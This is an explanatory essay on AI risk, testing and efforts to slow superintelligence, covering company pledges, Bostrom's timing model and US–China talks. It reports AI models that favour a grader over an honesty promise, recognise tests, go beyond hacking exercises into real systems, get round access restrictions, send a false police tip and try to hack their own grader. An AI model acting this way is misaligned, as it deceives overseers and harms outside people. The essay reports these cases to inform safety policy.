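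### When tests are a poor guide

The rule of three also assumes that the system and its circumstances are the same in the test as in real use. Three million trials of a machine that cannot disable its off switch reveal little about a later machine that can. No one can safely test how a superintelligence would behave with a real chance to seize power, because a failure would be the disaster that the test was meant to prevent.

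Even within one training run, a model's behaviour can change a good deal. *Reinforcement learning* trains a model by scoring its attempts and strengthening whatever earns a high score. The model may learn to please the grader that scores it rather than do what its developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, looked for this tendency in early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a run without safety training. They gave copies of each version opposite beliefs about what the grader rewarded, then made the copies choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a task.

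| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. On a set of 14 coding tests, the models also sided with the grader more as training went on. OpenAI puts its released models through safety training, so these figures do not show how often the public version of o3 would break a promise. But anyone who tested only the early version would have badly underestimated how strongly the late one pursued a high score.

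Højmark and colleagues also explain why good behaviour in tests can be uninformative. If the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, an obedient model and one that seeks only a high score behave identically, so no number of such trials would show a developer which one it had built. The difference would show up later, when there was no grader or when the grader could no longer affect anything the model was pursuing.

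Some models can also detect when someone is testing them. In examples that the researchers selected, models identified the experiment as a test and gave the answer they inferred the evaluators wanted. Suppose a system recognises 99 of every 100 tests and always behaves well in those it recognises. Then only 30,000 of 3 million trials provide any evidence about its behaviour elsewhere, and they rule out only failure rates above one in 10,000, rather than one in a million. A superintelligence might recognise every test, in which case the trials would provide no evidence about its behaviour elsewhere.

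Developers can make tests more realistic, or examine a model's internals for signs that it has detected a test. Both methods would have to keep working on a machine that is better than its testers at detecting tests, and nobody can confirm that before such a machine exists.

### How obedient are today's systems?

Real incidents provide evidence that staged tests cannot, and several occurred in 2026. The four break-ins that Anthropic found all happened during hacking exercises designed by one outside partner. The partner had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. The models therefore treated real computers as part of an exercise, which is the opposite problem from a system that behaves well because it suspects a test.

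Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, but most of those records came from work that gave the models little or no opportunity to break into anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which a model had that opportunity. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI systems, gave a model called Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with real internet access and without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models. In nine of 43 runs, about 21 per cent, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. The two rates are not directly comparable because they involve different models and degrees of severity, but they show how much a failure rate depends on the situations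 it covers.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports milder disobedience in more ordinary work, where Claude sometimes got round a restriction instead of stopping, for example to reach data that required payment or permission. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the harm minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the break-ins. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one case in which the company had asked a small model to invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and the model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

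Obedience, as defined at the start, includes stopping when told to stop. These systems sometimes treated barriers as problems to solve instead. Nothing they did looks like plotting against their makers, but a more capable system with the same tendency would get past more barriers.

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which chose to investigate and publish, so it cannot show whether Anthropic's models are more or less obedient than others. It also does not show that the problem is insoluble. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to escape from a test and alerts a person. Such a monitor does not make the model more obedient, but it may limit the damage while researchers look for a way to do so.

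### What safety cases claim

Since neither proof nor testing can yet show that an AI system is safe, developers combine what evidence they have into an argument. Operators of nuclear plants and oil rigs have long had to write such arguments, called safety cases. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report*, an early example from the AI industry, argues that the company's models of summer 2025 posed no significant risk of acting on their own in ways that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. It does not cover disasters in which people's harmful intentions are central. Its evidence includes tests of whether the models could sabotage work unnoticed, an automated audit of their behaviour and an evaluation by Apollo Research.

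Nobody has written a convincing safety case for a superintelligence. The claim in Anthropic's risk reports is much smaller than a guarantee of stability and obedience, because it concerns particular models with known abilities. The company now issues new reports every three to six months because the models keep changing.

A developer can argue that a system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that people would catch it in time, or that it would not try. Weakness is the easiest to show, because testers can set difficult tasks and watch the system fail, though they have to make sure it is not failing on purpose. A superintelligence would by definition not be weak, and it could probably outwit the people watching it. The developer would then have to argue that it would not try to cause a catastrophe, and the evidence for that claim is the worst of the three.

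Adding more safeguards may help less than it seems. If three safeguards each fail one time in 100, and fail independently, all three fail together one time in a million. But if a single weakness has a one in 200 chance of defeating all of them, the overall risk is about one in 200. Safeguards designed by similar people to stop the same machine are likely to share weaknesses, and a machine clever enough to find one might well find the rest. As with the ignition calculations, the chance of an error in the argument can be much larger than the calculated risk.

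### How long would a builder without rivals wait?

A builder might have reasons besides fear of a competitor not to wait for a guarantee. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure most of what kills them, including old age.

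Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive. Suppose they have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would give them 1,400, roughly how long people would live if they always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only options are to build it at once or never, building it increases average life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97 per cent, because 3 per cent of 1,400 years is about 40. If success would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

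A builder who can wait faces a different trade-off. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after success (1/1,400) and *p*₀ the risk of catastrophe if the builder launches today. Safety research reduces that risk continuously at rate *r*, so after *t* years it is *p*₀ exp(−*rt*). Expected life is longest if the builder launches after

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

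years, or immediately if the formula gives a negative number. By then the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

The starting risk does not appear in this second expression, so it affects how long the builder waits but not the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile. The table applies the formulas to three speeds of safety progress.

| | Risk falls 2% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
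|---|---|---|---|
| Launch once the risk is down to | 54% | 19% | 3.4% |
| Wait if it starts at 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| Wait if it starts at 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| Wait if it starts at 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Wait if it starts at 80% | 20 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

In the middle column, a builder who starts with a 50 per cent risk waits a little over nine years and then launches with a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone. At that point, another year of research would cut the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2 per cent of people would die during that year and miss the very long life they could otherwise have expected. If the builder insisted on a risk of one in a million, the wait would be about 125 years, and about 95 per cent of the people the delay was meant to protect would have died by then.

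If people care less about the distant future, discounting it at 3 per cent a year, Bostrom's nine-year wait becomes about 11 years. Reluctance to gamble with one's life also lengthens the wait, while the prospect of a much better life shortens it. He expects safety research to go fastest just after someone has built the system, when researchers can study the real thing. He therefore advises developing the technology quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before full release.

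A pause at that stage relies on keeping the finished system confined while people study it. The break-ins of 2026 happened during evaluations, because somebody had set up the confinement wrongly. With a superintelligence, the builder might run much of the risk before launch. Bostrom acknowledges that a leading developer can pause alone only while its lead lasts, and he puts that lead at a few months at most.

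### Objections to counting only the living

Readers on the website LessWrong objected that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. One expected people to quote it as a case for speeding up, despite its disclaimer that it supports no particular policy. Bostrom replied that, all things considered, he would not endorse this way of counting, but he thought it worth working out as one part of a larger view.

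Averages can also hide how likely disaster is. At a 97 per cent risk, everyone would very probably die within the year, and the average lifespan stays high only because survivors in the remaining 3 per cent of cases would live so long. Most people would refuse such a bet. They also want things that a count of life-years leaves out, such as a future for their children and a world that does not end. The case for accepting so high a risk also depends heavily on the promised 1,400 years. If success would extend life by only 20 years, a builder who started at a 50 per cent risk, with the risk falling by 10 per cent a year, would wait about 20 years and launch at about 6 per cent.

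The most far-reaching objection is that extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from existing. For someone who counts them, the main drawback of delay is the chance that something else destroys humanity first, rather than the deaths of people now alive. Suppose that chance is 0.1 per cent a year, and safety research again cuts the risk from superintelligence by 10 per cent a year. A builder who starts at a 50 per cent risk would then give humanity the best chance of surviving by waiting about 38 years, until the risk is down to about 0.9 per cent.

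Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the same two dangers and is surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He worries that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. With the numbers above, waiting for odds of one in a million would make sense only if the combined chance of extinction from all other dangers were below about one in nine million per year. Removing the rivals would therefore lengthen the wait, perhaps by decades, but a builder who reasoned in either of these ways would still launch without anything Bess would call a guarantee.

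## AI companies' promises to wait

Bostrom's lone builder could wait for as long as waiting was worthwhile, but frontier companies have rivals, and their promises to hold back have usually depended on what those rivals do.

### OpenAI's charter and Anthropic's first model

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. It suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

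If the runner-up joined the leader, the leader could take more precautions, because nobody would be close behind. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is close enough to AGI and careful enough for the clause to apply, and it has never publicly applied it to anyone. If Hassabis is right that AGI is two to three years away, the time to apply it may come soon. Since making the promise, OpenAI has moved its business into a for-profit corporation, whose investors would lose heavily if it stopped competing and helped Google or Anthropic instead.

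Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, delayed releasing Claude without asking other companies to wait. It had a working version by the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and quickly gained a huge number of users. Anthropic released Claude the following March, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Anthropic might have been first to market if it hadn't waited, but it released Claude only about four months after ChatGPT.

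### The letter of March 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published an open letter to all AI laboratories. Its signatories wanted the laboratories to pause training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted companies to use the time to write shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not quickly agree to pause.

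No major laboratory announced a pause in response to the March 2023 open letter asking for one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, but he was describing its existing plans and criticised the letter. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, and in December it said the model beat GPT-4 on most tests. Elon Musk signed the letter shortly after registering a new AI company, xAI, which released its first model that November.

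In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because companies would have had no good use for the time. The models of 2023 could do little to deceive people or act on their own. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, and says today's models are far more informative.

It is reasonable to argue that researchers can learn how to control dangerous systems only from systems that are nearly dangerous, but this argument makes postponement harder. It will always seem too early to stop until a company has a nearly dangerous system, and by then the company will have spent a great deal of money on it and will expect to earn much more.

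### Safety frameworks

In 2023, the leading AI companies began publishing frameworks that listed the abilities they considered dangerous and the safeguards they would need before going further. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company sets for itself.

| Company | Promise | Exception |
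|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2023) | Pause training of stronger models if safeguards fall behind | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state on course to cause a catastrophe |
| OpenAI (2023) | Release no model above a set level of risk, and stop developing any at the highest level until safeguards reduce the risk | Added in 2025: may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
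| Google DeepMind (2024) | Add protections when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability | Stated in 2025: may depend on whether other developers adopt similar protections |

To use its exception, OpenAI would first have to confirm that the rival's release had changed the overall risk, announce publicly that it was relaxing its requirements, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions would limit the damage, but the least careful developer's safeguards would still be the standard that everyone else had to exceed.

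Anthropic's framework affected how it released its products. In May 2025 it added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. But Anthropic never announced a pause in training under the original framework. In February 2026 it withdrew its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind, but kept a narrower commitment to delay if it was ahead of its rivals and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. It also promised to publish regular risk reports and a plan for improving safety.

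The company's main reason was that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to study the most advanced systems. It added that dangerous abilities had proved hard to measure, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could achieve the strictest safeguards alone. A company founded to be cautious gave up its most demanding promise and cited its competitors as the main reason, which is almost exactly what Bess's second premise predicts.

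### A call for prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support. The first condition is close to Bess's. Tens of thousands of people signed within days, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Of the public appeals, this one came nearest to asking for postponement, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign it, so it got no promise to wait from their companies.

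### Employees and executives ask for a slower pace

In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed a system of regulation. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted the government to require tests for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown. They did not ask for a slowdown because they believed the tools did not yet exist. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that slowing down would provide badly needed time but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

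John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted AI laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. A letter dated 4 September on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) urged the laboratories to go further and negotiate a pacing agreement that outsiders could check.

A few days later an Anthropic employee resigned, saying that the industry's leaders were "gambling with our lives". On 12 September Amodei published his essay. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that a group of OpenAI's AI agents had launched cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and had tried to hack the program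 that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over computers across the whole internet.

His plan had three steps.

| Step | What it involves | Who was committed to it in September |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts with access like an employee's check safety practices and report incidents | Anthropic |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Nobody |
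| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones | Nobody |

The only binding step let outsiders watch Anthropic's work but did not slow it. Amodei said some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law is an obvious obstacle, since it often forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce.

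Altman and Musk endorsed the call the same day, as Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Hassabis also backed the call's direction. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that left them to police themselves. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, point out that 11 weeks after the essay there was still no new law or real enforcement.

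### The appeals of 30 November

On 30 November the companies tried again, within hours of one another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and limits on the pace of the frontier as a whole. The law would let the government block a dangerous model's training, internal use or release.

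Under the speed limit, a company that trained a model significantly more capable than earlier ones would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could extend the wait. Amodei wants to prevent a chain in which each model builds the next without human intervention or understanding, and the wait would give people time to examine each model before it is used to develop another.

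Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence. Laboratories would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each one. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

Anthropic also announced that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve later ones. It said it had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the choice of 14 days, rather than the recommended 60 to 90, to pressure from investors and competitors.

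### Did anything slow down?

By 30 November, Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause probably cost the company some revenue. But Anthropic can still train stronger models and use them internally, and internal use speeds up AI research. On the same day, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards, though the attack would take an impractical amount of computing power.

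Until then, the companies had seemed to compete much as usual that autumn. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, two months after Amodei's first essay. By 17 November, the research group Epoch AI had published tests of that model and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. On 19 November, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, at $83 each.

Amodei calls the six-week training delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reported that Amodei said the delay was mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and was not a response to any security incident. Preventing theft also serves Anthropic's commercial interests, so the delay is an imperfect measure of how much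 it would give up for public safety.

The effect on dangerous capabilities is probably much smaller than six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimated the effects with a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group.

| Measure | Median estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days, if it applied to every improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
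| Wait of 14 days, if it applied throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks, respectively |
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |

Lifland thinks the last figure is slightly too low. The figure is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the company can begin training in January with better methods than it had in November. Waiting periods are more effective because they keep the newest model out of that research, although the company can still use the previous one.

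These estimates are very uncertain, but simple arithmetic also suggests a short delay. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before a critical level of capability. A 14-day wait for each would add at most 84 days. Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's approach to driving towards the edge of the Grand Canyon in fog and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, but he now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison.

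In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland estimates that even the waiting period Amodei wants written into law would add less than half a year, unless the agency lengthened it or blocked some models altogether. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

### The charge of regulatory capture

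David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council of science advisers, accused Amodei of seeking *regulatory capture*, in which rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to control. Audits and risk assessments are largely fixed costs, which a giant company with one family of models can easily absorb. A small firm that adapts many models for different customers might have to pay them repeatedly.

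VandeHei and Allen reply that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and alter. Regulating small models might therefore be worthwhile, but that doesn't show that small firms could afford to comply. A better answer is that Amodei's proposals are for frontier companies, so most small firms would be exempt if Congress defined the frontier narrowly enough.

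The details of the plan also don't fit the accusation well. A company trying to capture its regulators would probably want one lenient federal law that overrode stricter state laws and protected it from lawsuits, but Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes him as saying that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from liability for harm. The waiting period would most burden the company with the best model, arguably Anthropic in November 2026, because that company would have the most to gain from using its model in its research.

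Sacks's charge is more plausible against OpenAI's June proposal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI had worked out how to override state laws in far more detail than how to measure risk or set thresholds. A law written that way could remove existing rules at once and leave their replacements for later.

Other critics object to who is making the proposals. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but would not leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition makes the dangers worse, but notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei called for a slowdown. The company was also preparing to sell shares and talking of a potential market of $30 trillion. A general slowdown can benefit the leading company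 because it gives rivals less chance to overtake.

### Unable to stop, or unwilling?

The companies' behaviour has two plausible explanations. They may sincerely want to slow down but be unable to do so alone, as in a trust dilemma. Or they may have found that asking for rules makes them look responsible and has no downside for them while Congress does not act.

Amodei's statement that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" fits the first explanation. So does the number of employees who signed the July letter, since most had little to gain from it commercially. Axios reported in November that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees believed their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, and that some wanted to stop training new ones entirely. These employees know the systems firsthand, and the companies would hardly need them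 to be frightened if the campaign were only for show.

The companies had given up little by December, which supports the second explanation. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic's share price rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day it announced its delay. The rise may have had other causes, but investors evidently did not expect the delay to do the company much harm. VandeHei and Allen mention no comparable delay at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

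Executives could show which explanation is right without much risk. Each could sign a detailed commitment to stop at a stated threshold, which would take effect only once every major rival had signed it too. A company that keeps going only because its rivals do would lose nothing by signing first. The New York letter asked for something similar. The legal obstacles are real, but the companies could publish the terms they would accept and ask the government for permission. Amodei's five principles are a step in this direction, though he wrote them for legislators, not as a contract.

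Anthropic's record seems mixed. It acted on its caution by giving up months in 2022 and at least six weeks in 2026, but in between it withdrew its promise to pause, when a pause might have meant giving up far more. Amodei defends staying in the race by arguing that a successful and careful company can get others to adopt its standards. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in the same practices. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argues that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence leads others to pursue it too, and that the company could set a good example from second place.

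### What the companies would wait for

None of these plans requires companies to wait for a guarantee of safety before building superintelligence. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. He believes that careful work can make the risks very small but never zero, and says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. That puts the burden of proof on those who doubt AI can be built safely, whereas Bess would put it on the builders.

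Altman and Brockman's thresholds are closer to postponement, because a laboratory could not pass one without proving that its safeguards worked. But the two men proposed the thresholds as shared limits, and OpenAI did not promise to observe them if other laboratories didn't. They also warned that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. If they are right, proving that a machine had the right aims might not be enough to justify building it.

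## Governments and a possible US–China agreement

A company can ask its government to restrain domestic rivals, but restraining foreign ones requires an agreement between governments. Nearly all frontier companies are American or Chinese, so an agreement between the United States and China could resolve much of the problem. The two governments began regular talks on AI in 2026. By early December they had agreed to warn each other of serious incidents and to keep humans involved in major military decisions, but neither had promised to slow AI development.

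### The talks of 2026

When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials held the first session in September during trade talks in the United States, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments announced further exchanges and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements.

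| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" in the American name for the talks means AI in general, not just machines far cleverer than people. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and on 29 September he signed an order to replace it with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese announcement kept the old one.

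The incident channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's runaway AI system for a deliberate attack. AI agents at OpenAI had already attacked outside targets on their own, so this danger is real. But Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In mid-November, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

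Some people compare the channel to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The two governments agreed to set up the hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Both steps followed the Cuban Missile Crisis, which had frightened the two governments, and nothing comparable has happened with AI. Chinese officials may also find the precedent unattractive. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) reports that its writer mentioned Soviet–American nuclear coordination to a counterpart in Beijing, who replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

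Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had higher hopes for November. He said in a speech on the 10th that the two countries would share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the 19th. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major operations by itself, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

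The new rule extends an earlier agreement. *The Window Before the Workarounds* (China Focus, 2026) notes that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that a human must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new rule does not limit what either country may build, and it would be hard to check because an outsider cannot tell whether an officer makes a decision or merely approves what a machine recommends.

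The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on safety, but the "guardrails" may be only the military rule that Bessent described. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

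### What each government says about racing

The US government openly says that it wants to beat China in AI. Trump has called this the main thing in AI, and in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. At home, the administration prefers to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to the vice president (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

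The administration also objects to international rules in principle. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A treaty to postpone superintelligence would need the kind of shared authority he rejects.

At a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi called for shared rules and technical standards, and in Shenzhen he asked the United States to help keep AI under human control. China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main forum, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). These statements are weak evidence that China would stop, because a country that is behind gains from any rule that slows the one ahead.

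### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Some Chinese companies are trying to build superintelligence. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that it was the ultimate goal, and the company had already planned to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years. The best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones.

The Chinese government's aims are less clear. It has said since 2017 that it wants China to lead the world in AI by 2030, but its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is mainly about getting people and businesses to use AI.

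Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip they can buy under American licences. If China's government thought a lead of a few months would decide the future, it would probably want every chip it could get. But it may be preparing for a longer race with Chinese chips. Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that American restrictions will push the country's firms towards self-sufficiency. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are many years behind, though he has an interest in presenting American policy as a success.

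The evidence therefore suggests that companies in China are racing with state support, but that the state has not fully committed to being first. Rendall and colleagues reached a similar view in October. The state's position could change quickly if Chinese leaders decided that the United States was about to win, just as Stalin launched a crash programme to build an atomic bomb within weeks of Hiroshima.

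### A treaty to postpone superintelligence

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a complete draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They want a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it without catastrophic risk. They say this could take decades. Their condition is close to Bess's.

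The treaty's main limits apply to *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model.

| Operations in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The treaty's upper limit on training is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times as many as the treaty would permit. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another as large. Scher and colleagues set the limit cautiously because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and too high a limit could be disastrous.

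Governments would also have to locate the world's existing AI chips, using sales records, electricity use, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the few factories that make them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second in training, so 16 would take about a week to reach the treaty's lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

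At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the large collections of chips. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips could report how the chips were being used, which would reduce the need for inspections and allow more kinds of safe use. The treaty would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes compliance harder to check, and inspectors would interview researchers to look for violations.

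An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Countries that refused to join could face sanctions, visa bans and loss of access to chips. If these measures failed, the coalition would disrupt their projects, which could mean sabotage or force. Scher and colleagues consider worldwide enforcement essential. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without restraining anyone else, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

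The treaty's proponents do not expect governments to sign soon. They write that the political will "does not yet exist", and propose building up to the full agreement in stages. They admit that the treaty would give up the American lead, risk exposing secrets, cost companies money and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think racing is much more dangerous.

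The expectation that other countries would follow is plausible once Washington and Beijing are both badly frightened of superintelligence. But two governments that frightened would already want to stop, as in the Safe Harmony world of the racing models, and the treaty would mainly help them deal with those who cheat or stay out. The treaty offers less to a government that thinks the danger is small, as the Trump administration seems to.

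### How efficiency erodes the limits

A limit on training compute gets weaker as developers learn to do more with each operation. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that better methods had contributed more than extra computing power to recent gains in AI capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

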